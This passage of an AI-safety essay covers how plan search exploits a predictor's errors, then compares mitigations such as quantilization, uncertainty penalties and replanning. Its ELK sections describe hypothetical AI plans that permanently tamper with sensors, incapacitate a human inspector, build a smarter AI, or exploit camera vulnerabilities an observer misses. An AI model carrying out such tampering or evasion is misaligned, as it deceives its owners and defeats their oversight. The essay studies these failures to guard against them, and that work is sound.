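One objection is that a good predictor's probabilities would reflect that it had never observed a heated diamond. In the test case that Christiano and colleagues analyse, the predictor computes probabilities for everything it models, so an honest reporter could answer "60%" instead of "yes". The planner would then choose the familiar plan, rated 97%, over a plan rated 60%. As proved earlier, a planner that chooses by correct posterior means avoids the optimizer's curse.

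The reply works whenever the predictor really is unsure, but it can fail even when the predictor has an excellent calibration record, because the proof requires a stronger property than calibration on average.

Suppose the vault's records contain 10,000 forecasts of 99.9%, and the diamond was lost in ten of those cases, exactly as many as a 99.9% forecast implies. Nearly all the forecasts were for quiet nights, when doing nothing is enough. Five of the losses were ordinary bad luck. The other five were the only cases in which the vault used an exotic method, such as hot air. Now a robbery begins. The predictor rates no familiar plan above 97%, so the only plans rated 99.9% are exotic ones, and the vault will lose the diamond whichever of them it picks.

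A predictor that was calibrated on exotic plans during robberies, as well as on its confident forecasts overall, would avoid this. But five cases in 10,000 have little influence on training, and the training data may include no examples of the method the search finds. An honest reporter conveys only the predictor's own uncertainty, so it can't warn anyone about a possible error that this uncertainty doesn't reflect.

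The owner could also ask about evidence instead of outcomes. If she asks how many recordings show a diamond in a furnace, and the predictor keeps track of what it learned from, the honest answer is none. Questioning can therefore reveal something, but it is hard to know which questions to ask. The predictor may also have no recording of a diamond in a room with a green door, and that gap is harmless. A complicated plan will have thousands of such gaps, and an owner who vetoed every plan with a gap would have very few left.

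### Learning from the loss

After the hot-air plan is carried out, the camera shows an empty pedestal. Engineers add the footage to the training data, and the predictor learns that diamonds burn. Learning from losses this way would work well if diamonds were cheap and robberies frequent, but diamonds are expensive and robberies are rare.

Learning from losses could still be slow. Suppose there are twenty equally common kinds of mistaken plan, which together make up one plan in a thousand, and each loss corrects the predictor about one kind. After ten losses, a search over 10,000 plans would still choose a harmful one more than 99% of the time, because the list would contain an average of five. Even with only one kind left, the search would choose a harmful plan 39% of the time. Improving the predictor this way helps much more if the owner also keeps the search small while the predictor learns.

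Learning from experience doesn't help when a loss can't be undone. If the vault holds the only diamond, we would learn the lesson too late. Christiano and colleagues give a similar reason for studying the worst case. They fear that methods that work for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop new ones. Their concern is about alignment methods, but it applies equally to a predictor's knowledge of the world, because there may not be a long series of small failures to learn from.

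Some mistakes also leave no trace in the footage, so the predictor has nothing to learn from.

### Facts the predictor stops tracking

The post *Is ELK enough?* describes a case where the predictor's forecasts are perfect and the reporter is perfectly honest, but the reporter still gives the wrong answer about the diamond. The plan permanently tampers with every sensor, feeding them whatever they would have recorded if the vault had done nothing. The post calls this "going into the matrix".

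From that point on, the real diamond's position doesn't affect what the sensors will show, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it. It could reuse the same part of its model for the imaginary diamond in the fake footage, because that diamond behaves just as the real one would have. When the owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the reporter checks the only diamond in the predictor's model and answers yes, even if thieves took the real one hours ago.

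Unlike in the hot-air plan, where the footage would show that the forecast was wrong, the footage here will always match the forecast, so retraining on it corrects nothing. Someone could look inside the vault, but Christiano and colleagues count her as one more sensor. They worry most about the case where the vault incapacitates her and writes her report itself.

The owner can handle this example by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must have computed the answer, because it can stop tracking the real diamond only if it has predicted that the tampering is permanent. The post then describes a second plan, in which the vault builds a new AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what the new AI will do, but it can predict that the sensors will keep showing a diamond, much as a chess player facing Magnus Carlsen can predict the result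 but not his moves. It might therefore never compute whether any tampering takes place, and the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI capable of tampering.

In both examples some question reveals the problem, and according to the post neither example shows that the task is impossible. The worry is that each new type of plan may require a new question and nobody will think of them all. The author claims only that such a lazy predictor would be too efficient and accurate to rule out in a worst-case analysis, not that it is likely.

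The reporter also meets ELK's requirements here, because the predictor has no information about where the real diamond is. A planner that relied only on the question about the diamond would still favour these plans, because the reporter answers yes for all of them.

### A planner that knows more than the predictor

The first commenter under the post accepted that an honest AI can give false answers about things it doesn't know. But the commenter pointed out that such an AI can't use those things to betray anyone, and asked how the stories would end in disaster. The author replied that the planner and the predictor may be separate systems, so the planner could prepare a betrayal that the predictor didn't know about because it had stopped tracking the relevant facts.

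A brute-force planner only works through a list, so it has no knowledge of its own, but a planner that is itself a trained network might have a good deal. The commenter compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the text alone. Christiano and colleagues have a similar example in which one person operates the vault and another, equally able, watches. The camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that either of them could find. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks for those, and wrongly concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera.

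For this reason the commenter thought a separate planner was obviously doomed, at least in the worst case. The commenter preferred a single network whose shared layers contain nearly all the relevant knowledge, with small separate outputs for forecasting, planning and reporting. A reporter attached to those layers could access the planner's knowledge. The author agreed that the post's examples wouldn't really apply to such a system, and concluded that the post is basically a hardness result for ELK without access to the planner. The author added that the ELK report doesn't mention control of the planner as a requirement.

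A second commenter imagined a simpler planner that searches, perhaps by brute force, for the plan the reporter rates best. They asked why such a planner would be under any pressure to pick a plan that looks good to the predictor but is secretly bad, and whether this was Goodhart's curse applied to "the predictor's own understanding of the situation" instead of to the reporter. The first commenter didn't adopt that explanation, and replied that they had never meant for plans to be chosen by the reporter's verdict. In their setup, the planner proposes a plan, people use the reporter to understand what the plan would do, and their ratings train the planner. Even if the planner did offer several plans for the reporter to judge, the first commenter would still object that the planner has information about how and why it chose them that the predictor lacks.

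The two commenters described different failures. For a brute-force planner, the answer to the second commenter's question is yes. The planner chooses the hot-air plan because the predictor overrates it, which requires no hidden knowledge or motive. In the first commenter's case, the planner knows about the harm, so a reporter with access to the planner could reveal it. Such a reporter would find nothing to reveal about the hot-air plan, because neither the planner nor the predictor knows that diamonds burn.

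The first commenter's arrangement also changes the argument's second premise but doesn't remove it. If people rate the hot-air plan highly because the reporter's output indicates that the diamond will be safe, training makes the planner propose more plans like it. The selection then happens during training instead of just before the vault acts.

### Would a rival make the same mistakes?

The first commenter's opening remark suggests a broader reply to the argument. A hostile AI with the same predictor wouldn't know that diamonds burn either, so it couldn't plan to burn one. If the owner's AI knows everything a rival knows and reports it honestly, she may have all the protection she needs against being outwitted, and her remaining risks are those any AI of the same ability would run.

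Christiano and colleagues make a similar but weaker claim. They compare a solution with the "unaligned benchmark", the AI that developers would build if they didn't care about honesty. An honest version should cost about as much to train and run and should predict about as well, but it doesn't have to predict better.

The condition that the AI be "just as smart as unaligned AI" comes from an appendix on how honest reports could guide an AI's choices over the long run. A person chooses which possible version of herself tomorrow she would most trust to decide, for example one who has eaten and whom nobody has harmed. That version chooses the next, and so on, so nobody today has to judge the distant future. Meanwhile, the AI keeps everyone safe and acquires the resources that later versions may need. The authors currently expect this to turn out well if the AI is as smart as an unaligned one,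 is minimally competent at reasoning about people, and answers questions about predicted futures honestly. Their expectation is only about this scheme, which they describe as rough, and they don't claim that mistakes are harmless when a rival shares them.

A footnote to the same appendix describes a form of the selection problem. The person you trust most may be unusually likely to choose badly because of "adverse selection", in which case delegating to a range of people may be better than relying on that one person.

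They come closest to the reply in a passage about breathing. Suppose a slightly different atmosphere would gradually drive people mad, too slowly for an observer to notice. The authors would like the AI to recognize such changes and, where possible, keep people in conditions like those they are adapted to. They think a slow, conservative approach with fairly simple reasoning would be good enough, because there is no intelligent adversary to outwit. They currently see this as a general challenge that comes with rapid technological change, rather than a problem with alignment as such.

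That is a reasonable way to divide the research, but the point about adversaries is less convincing when a strong search chooses among atmospheres. If the predictor overrates a harmful atmosphere, the search can find it as reliably as an enemy would.

The reply holds against deliberate betrayal, since an AI can't intend a harm it has no idea of. It also shows that an owner whose AI makes these mistakes isn't necessarily at a disadvantage against rivals. But two AIs with the same predictor may make different mistakes, because each selects for errors in whatever it is trying to maximize. An AI that chooses plans by how safe people will be tends to pick ones whose safety the predictor overestimates. If a rival chooses by profit instead, and profit is unrelated to safety, it will tend to overestimate its plans' profit, but its beliefs about their safety will be right on average.

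The safety-minded AI usually still does better on safety. In the earlier case with normal errors and 100 plans, it would expect a safety of 3.5 and get 1.8, while the indifferent rival would expect and get 0. But in the case where one plan in a thousand was a disaster, a search over 10,000 plans produced an average true value of −3.7. There the safety-minded AI would do more damage than one that ignored safety. The comparison would be different for a rival that gained from harming people.

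The comparison with a rival is even less useful for judging irreversible harm, because the size of the loss doesn't depend on who else would have caused it. Suppose ten owners have vaults, and each vault has a 10% chance of choosing a plan that destroys its diamond. If the vaults make independent mistakes, there is a 65% chance that at least one diamond is destroyed, but only one chance in ten billion that all of them are. If the vaults all use the same predictor and make the same choice, both chances are 10%. Identical mistakes are therefore safer when losing one diamond would ruin everyone, but far more dangerous when saving one would be enough. In either case, sharing the mistake doesn't lower any one owner's risk below 10%.

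## Methods that reduce each kind of error

An owner who can't find out where her predictor is wrong can still limit the damage. She can restrict which plans the search may choose, give some forecasts less weight, or have the vault take new observations before it finishes acting. Bayesian shrinkage mostly corrects the forecast, while these methods also change which plan the vault carries out.

### Quantilization

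Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work. The designers start from a trusted distribution of plans, such as one that gives each plan the probability that a person would use it. The planner ranks these plans by predicted value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it could draw 1,000 plans, keep the ten with the highest predicted value and carry out one of them at random. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer over the plans in that distribution.

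The method comes with a guarantee that is easy to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the planner picks it. The top plans have a total probability of q under D, so the planner divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. All other plans get zero. (If the cutoff falls in the middle of a plan's probability, that plan gets a smaller share.) So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is zero or more. Then

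Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a plan drawn from the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't use the ratings, so the bound holds however wrong the predictor is.

In the earlier worked example, one plan in a thousand was a disaster worth −10, and the predictor's ratings of these disasters varied widely. If the trusted distribution is the whole mixture of plans, including the disasters, quantilization gives these averages.

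| Fraction q | Predicted value | Upper limit on chance of disaster | Actual chance of disaster | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1% | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 10% | 1.9% | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 100% | 12% | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 5.5 | 100% | 68% | −5.6 |

At q = 0.01, the result is about as good as the best result plain search could achieve in that case. Demski and Garrabrant worry about the rows below it. They call q a knob that seems to improve performance as the owner turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. If trusted plans are overrated by at most e on average, and the owner accepts an average overestimate of r, she can set q to e/r. But they see no obvious way to estimate e or choose r.

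A search that compares N plans drawn from the trusted distribution has the same kind of guarantee. It can choose plan a only if a is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N × D(a). By this measure, comparing 100 random plans is no riskier than quantilizing with q = 0.01. Quantilizing achieves the highest average rating possible under the same limit on every plan's probability, because it gives the top-rated plans as much probability as the limit allows. Gradient ascent has no such limit, because it can construct plans that the trusted distribution would almost never produce.

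Limiting every plan's probability is also stricter than the KL penalty. In the earlier example, a language model raised the probability of an enormous error from about 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 with almost no increase in divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it only to about 10⁻¹⁶. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* adds that a planner that maximizes a weighted mixture of predicted value and closeness to the trusted distribution tends to settle on one plan. If that plan is very rare under the trusted distribution, the possible loss has no limit.

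### When the trusted plans include catastrophes

The guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of what the trusted distribution already causes. If one trusted plan in 100,000 destroys the diamond, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might destroy it once in 1,000 plans. With a new plan every night, the chance of losing the diamond within a year could then be 31%.

The risk is highest when the catastrophic plans all have high ratings. Suppose that one trusted plan in a thousand is catastrophic, like the plan to fill the vault with hot air, and that the predictor rates all of these above every ordinary plan. They make up a tenth of the top 1%, so the quantilizer picks one 10% of the time, the most the bound allows. A search over 100 plans would also pick one about 10% of the time. Raising q to 0.1 would cut the risk to 1%, but the quantilizer would then choose at random from the top-rated tenth of plans,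 most of which are only moderately good.

Designers could try to keep such plans out by trusting only what people have done. But few people would heat a vault to 900 °C or think of the best plans for it, so this approach would tend to exclude both. With q = 0.01, the planner is at most 100 times as likely as a person to choose any given plan, so it will hardly ever find a clever plan that people use once in a billion times.

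Errors that cancel also weaken the guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's theorem to cases where the predictor underrates some plans. Suppose that the error X averages at most k over the trusted plans and that the predictor never underrates a plan by more than b. Then X + b is never negative, so the harm bound applies to it, and the chosen plan's average error is at most

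k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With k = 0, b = 1 and q = 0.01, this bound is 99 points, and the error can be that large. If the predictor overrates 1% of plans by 99 points and underrates the rest by 1 point, its average error is zero, but a quantilizer picks only overrated plans. If the predictor may underrate plans by any amount, quantilization has no guarantee, and Carey proves that only imitation has one. MIRI gives a related warning about settings where ordinary actions tend to have extremely high or low value.

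### Three tests of quantilization

Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks with misstated goals. In the first, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, but the true goal was to reach a finish line quickly. In the second, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, but the true goal was to stay up and move forward. The third was a pinball game that players could exploit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards.

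The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the optimizers on all three tasks. The optimized robot leaned forward and fell over. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee covers only pinball, so it didn't predict where the method would help most. Carey suggests that results may fall short of the theory because the quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations instead of the full trusted distribution, and because they imitated the best demonstrations only approximately.

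These tasks involved faulty goals rather than faulty forecasts. But Carey notes that other researchers had independently arrived at quantilization for planning with a learned model.

### One large decision or many small ones

Quantilizing each step of a plan separately can be much riskier than quantilizing the whole plan. Suppose that one trusted plan in 100 opens the air valve fully and one in 100 turns the heater to maximum, independently, so one in 10,000 does both. Either is harmless alone, but together they burn the diamond. If the predictor gives both settings top ratings, and the vault chooses each setting separately with q = 0.1, it picks each one 10% of the time and both 1% of the time, which is 100 times the trusted rate. Quantilizing the two settings together with q = 0.1 would raise the rate of the combination to at most ten times the trusted rate.

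Over a long series of n decisions, the factor could grow as (1/q)ⁿ. MIRI therefore lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers do badly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a different kind of bound for agents that act over many steps. Its agent chooses among states whose observed reward is at least δ, roughly in proportion to how many such states each course of action visits. If ten of 1,000 such states have a faulty reward and are really worth nothing, the agent still averages at least 0.99δ. The paper calls its general bound weak because an agent typically spends only a small fraction of its time in high-reward states.

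### Pessimistic estimates

A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each rating. The benefit is clearest if the result L(a) is a true lower limit, so that L(a) ≤ V(a) for every plan. Let k be the plan with the highest L and m the truly best plan. Then

V(k) ≥ L(k) ≥ L(m) = V(m) − (V(m) − L(m)).

The planner loses at most the amount by which it underrates the best plan. Being very unsure about bad plans does not raise this limit, even if there are a million of them. The drawback is that the planner passes over good plans it is unsure about.

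Even a rough penalty can help when the noise differs between plans and the planner knows how large it is. In the earlier case of ten actions, a bad action with a noisy rating had the highest rating 90% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation of each action's error from its rating reduces this to 40%, and subtracting two reduces it to 5%.

Planners usually have to estimate their uncertainty, commonly by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the disagreement about an action as the average squared distance between the predictors' forecasts and their mean. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes high disagreement as a sign that a model is extrapolating beyond its training data. It also mentions Plan2Explore, a method that seeks out disagreement instead of avoiding it, to collect data where the model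 is weakest.

Disagreement only reveals errors that the predictors don't share. Three of the earlier straight-line predictors of motor power, each trained on different recordings, would all rate a power of 20 at about 161, although its true value is 0. Because they agree, the penalty would be tiny. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that, with enough training, a whole ensemble can settle on the same inaccurate model. More ordinary data would then reduce the disagreement without making the plan safer.

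### Tests of averaging and penalties

*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) compared one predictor with a group of three in 18 configurations, using sets of candidate plans. With the group, the planner chose plans by the predictors' average rating, and some versions subtracted a penalty when the predictors disagreed.

| Penalty weight | Configurations better than one predictor | Median gain in points |
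|---|---|---|
| 0 (average only) | 16 of 18 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 14 of 18 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 12 of 18 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 11 of 18 | 0.7 |

Averaging helped a little, but the penalty removed some of that gain. When the planner replanned during the task on Push-T, however, the penalty raised success slightly, from 90.8% to 92.0%, possibly because a planner that builds its own plans has more chances to find unfamiliar ones. The paper ran this comparison on only one task.

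In the same study, between 0% and 28% of the error was independent when the predictors differed only in their random starting points. If 28% of the error variance is independent, averaging three predictors reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 10%, compared with 42% for fully independent errors. Combining predictors trained in different ways increased both the independent share and the gain in all six model-task pairs examined.

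Other results also depend on the task. In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026), penalizing disagreement improved success at some weights on three tasks, including Push-T and Reacher, but every weight tried on TwoRoom made the planner worse. On Reacher, the gains from stronger penalties shrank when the researchers repeated the test with more random seeds. If they had picked those weights because of the early results, this would be a small example of the optimizer's curse.

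An ensemble can forecast more accurately than a single model and still lead to worse plans. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot had to cross a small arena with fixed and moving obstacles. An ensemble of three predictors had a mean squared error of 0.90, compared with 1.47 for a single learned model. But the robot collided in 38% of episodes when it planned with the ensemble and in 14% with the single model. The experiment tested the ensemble as a source of forecasts, so it isn't direct evidence about penalties.

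### Bounding-box inference

Talvitie and colleagues studied agents that use a model only where it seems reliable. In their test problem, Go-Right, an agent walks down a corridor and wins a prize if it arrives just as a status light reaches full brightness. Two prize lights come on when it wins. The status light follows a fixed pattern, but their limited model can't predict it because the model uses only the present brightness. The model gives each prize light a one-in-three chance of coming on, so it gives the agent a one-in-nine chance of winning.

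An agent could test such a model by running it many times and checking how much the results vary. Among 40 runs that reach the prize, there is a 99% chance that at least one predicts a win, so the agent can detect the model's uncertainty. The researchers then used ten prize lights instead of two, which didn't change the task. The model now assigned a win a probability of 1 in 59,049, so the chance that any of 40 runs would predict one fell below 0.1%. The runs agreed almost perfectly, although the model was just as inadequate as before.

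Bounding-box inference replaces the sampled runs with limits. At each step it computes the lowest and highest values each quantity could take, then carries them forward to get a range for the final result. When the range is wide, the agent gives the model's forecast less weight and relies more on real experience. The extra prize lights don't affect the range, because a win is still possible however unlikely the model makes it. With ten lights and decision-tree models, this method still beat Q-learning, which learns from experience without a model, while the methods based on repeated runs failed.

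The range is often too wide because the method assumes that every quantity can reach its extreme value at the same time. Neural networks widen it further by passing loose limits from one layer to the next, and the agent seemed to use its model less with them. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed arm, bounding boxes prevented the failures caused by careless use of the model but did only about as well as Q-learning. In Go-Right, the model made a good plan look bad, so the results there show that the method protects against model error in general, not specifically against overrated plans.

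The method also needs a way to set the limits. One option the paper suggests is to record the largest errors the model has made and add them to its forecasts. For the straight-line predictor, this gives a range from 160 to 162 at a motor power of 20, but the true value is 0. Talvitie and colleagues say that their method deals with models too simple to fit the data, and that detecting a lack of data remains future work. So the method can help with extremal errors if the recordings contain some sign of them, but not with errors caused by something the recordings don't include, such as the fuse blowing.

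### Detecting unfamiliar plans

Predictors do worse away from their training data, as Jia and colleagues also note, so the vault could reject any plan too far from that data.

A detector that misses some bad plans could still help a great deal. In the worked case with 10,000 plans, the search chose a disaster 53% of the time, and the average true value of the chosen plan was −3.7. If a detector caught nine in ten of the bad plans, those figures would be about 7% and 2.5. With 100,000 plans, the chance of a disaster would be back above 40% even with the detector. Catching nine in ten bad plans in effect makes them ten times rarer, so the search can consider roughly ten times as many plans at the same risk.

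This assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss a bad plan whatever the plan's rating. That may be optimistic, because Tian and colleagues found that the distance between predicted outcomes and training data identified failing plans no better than chance. A detector has to examine the actions as well as the outcome, and perhaps combinations of actions.

Another approach keeps the search away from unfamiliar plans. In *Back on Track* (2026), an existing controller operates a robot, and a monitor activates a planner when the controller gets into trouble. The planner varies its actions only in directions that the recorded data support, and it leaves the gripper to the controller. According to the paper, this reduces exploitation of the world model but doesn't eliminate it. It also restricts the robot to solutions similar to its past ones.

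Detection happens before the vault acts, so the plan doesn't have to be reversible. But detection assumes that refusing to act is safe, or at least that the owner can undo the consequences of waiting. If robbers are already at the door and the detector rejects every good plan, the diamond may be stolen before anyone can approve one.

### Short horizons and replanning

A planner can also carry out only the start of its plan, observe what happened and then plan again. The planner in *Back on Track* does this, handing control back after a few actions. Each new plan starts from what was observed rather than what was predicted, so errors have less time to build up. If each step adds an independent error of the same size, the total error after 30 steps is about 2.4 times as large as after five. Zhang and Li's maze planner benefited from replanning in this way.

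A planner that looks only a few steps ahead still has to judge what comes after them. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, most of the planners' overestimate was already present with ten-step plans. However, the version of the local optimizer that didn't start from a sampled plan was the least optimistic planner at ten steps and the most optimistic at 20 and 30, which may mean that longer plans gave it more errors to exploit.

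A wrong model can do harm even over one step. In Go-Right, Talvitie and colleagues used the model for only one simulated step of the forecast, and the agent still failed to learn a good policy. Replanning can also make things worse, as it did for Boney and colleagues' simulated running robot. If each new plan comes from a quantilizer, the risk factors can multiply, as they did with the valve and the heater.

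Replanning helps only if the vault can still recover from the actions it has already taken. The hot-air plan might allow this, because diamond burns slowly. If the vault weighed the diamond every few minutes, it could cool the room before much of the diamond was lost. The blown fuse would leave the door open after the first action, and detecting this would not close it. Checking more often therefore helps only if damage appears gradually and the sensors show it in time.

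### Does milder optimization solve anything?

Quantilization is one form of mild optimization, which means searching only as hard as the task requires. A common objection is that quantilization reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the planner still favors plans with high ratings. In the table above, for example, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 predicted a value of 3.0 and got about 2.2.

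The owner mainly cares about the harm, which can be bounded even if the forecast is still biased. With q = 0.01, the chance of a disaster in that case could not exceed 10%, however wrong the predictor was. If 10% is acceptable, it doesn't matter much that the forecast was too high. Otherwise, the owner needs a larger q or a safer trusted distribution.

A harder objection to answer is that a strong search can exploit any mistake in the definition of "mild" or "conservative". For example, a planner that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty will favour plans for which the penalty is too small, and it will find more of these as it searches more plans. Designers can't rule this out unless they know that the penalty is large enough for every plan the planner could consider.

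Quantilization is less exposed, because its bound holds for every possible pattern of harm and the planner can't change the trusted distribution. But the designers might get that distribution wrong. Suppose they train a network to generate plans like a person's, and 1% of its output is strange plans that no person would use. If the predictor overrates all of those plans, they fill the top 1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always chooses one of them. The bound still holds, but it is a multiple of the harm done by the network's plans rather than by people's.

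A mild planner might also build one that optimizes harder. Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that a satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, and building a maximizer may well be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if the trusted distribution makes it very unlikely. If one in a million plans drawn from that distribution builds a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose such a plan with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents.

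Mild optimization also sacrifices performance when the predictor is good. In Zhang and Li's Push-T experiments, a wider search raised the number of successes with a single plan from 18 to 97 out of 144 trials. Limiting the search for safety would have given up most of those successes.

| Method | Regressional error | Extremal error | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian shrinkage | Corrects the forecast, and the choice if noise differs between plans | Little effect unless the prior anticipates the bad plans | Needs the size of the errors and a prior | The prior is badly wrong about a few plans |
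| Quantilization | Reduces the overestimate by selecting less | Limits harm to 1/q times that of trusted plans | Gives up rare, excellent plans | Trusted plans include overrated catastrophes, or decisions combine |
| Averaging predictors | Reduces errors that they don't share | Helps only if they extrapolate differently | Several models to train and run | The predictors share most of their error |
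| Penalty for disagreement | Avoids plans with noisy ratings | Avoids unfamiliar plans on which the predictors disagree | Passes over good plans | The predictors agree on a mistake |
| Bounding-box inference | Gives less weight to forecasts with a wide range | Helps if the recordings contain signs of the error | Often uses the model too little | The recordings never showed the failure |
| Rejecting unfamiliar plans | Little effect | Makes bad plans rarer in the search | False alarms, and delay when waiting is dangerous | Bad plans look familiar |
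| Short horizons with replanning | Replaces some forecasts with observations | Can interrupt a bad plan | More computation, and less foresight if plans are short | The first action does permanent harm, or the sensors don't show it |
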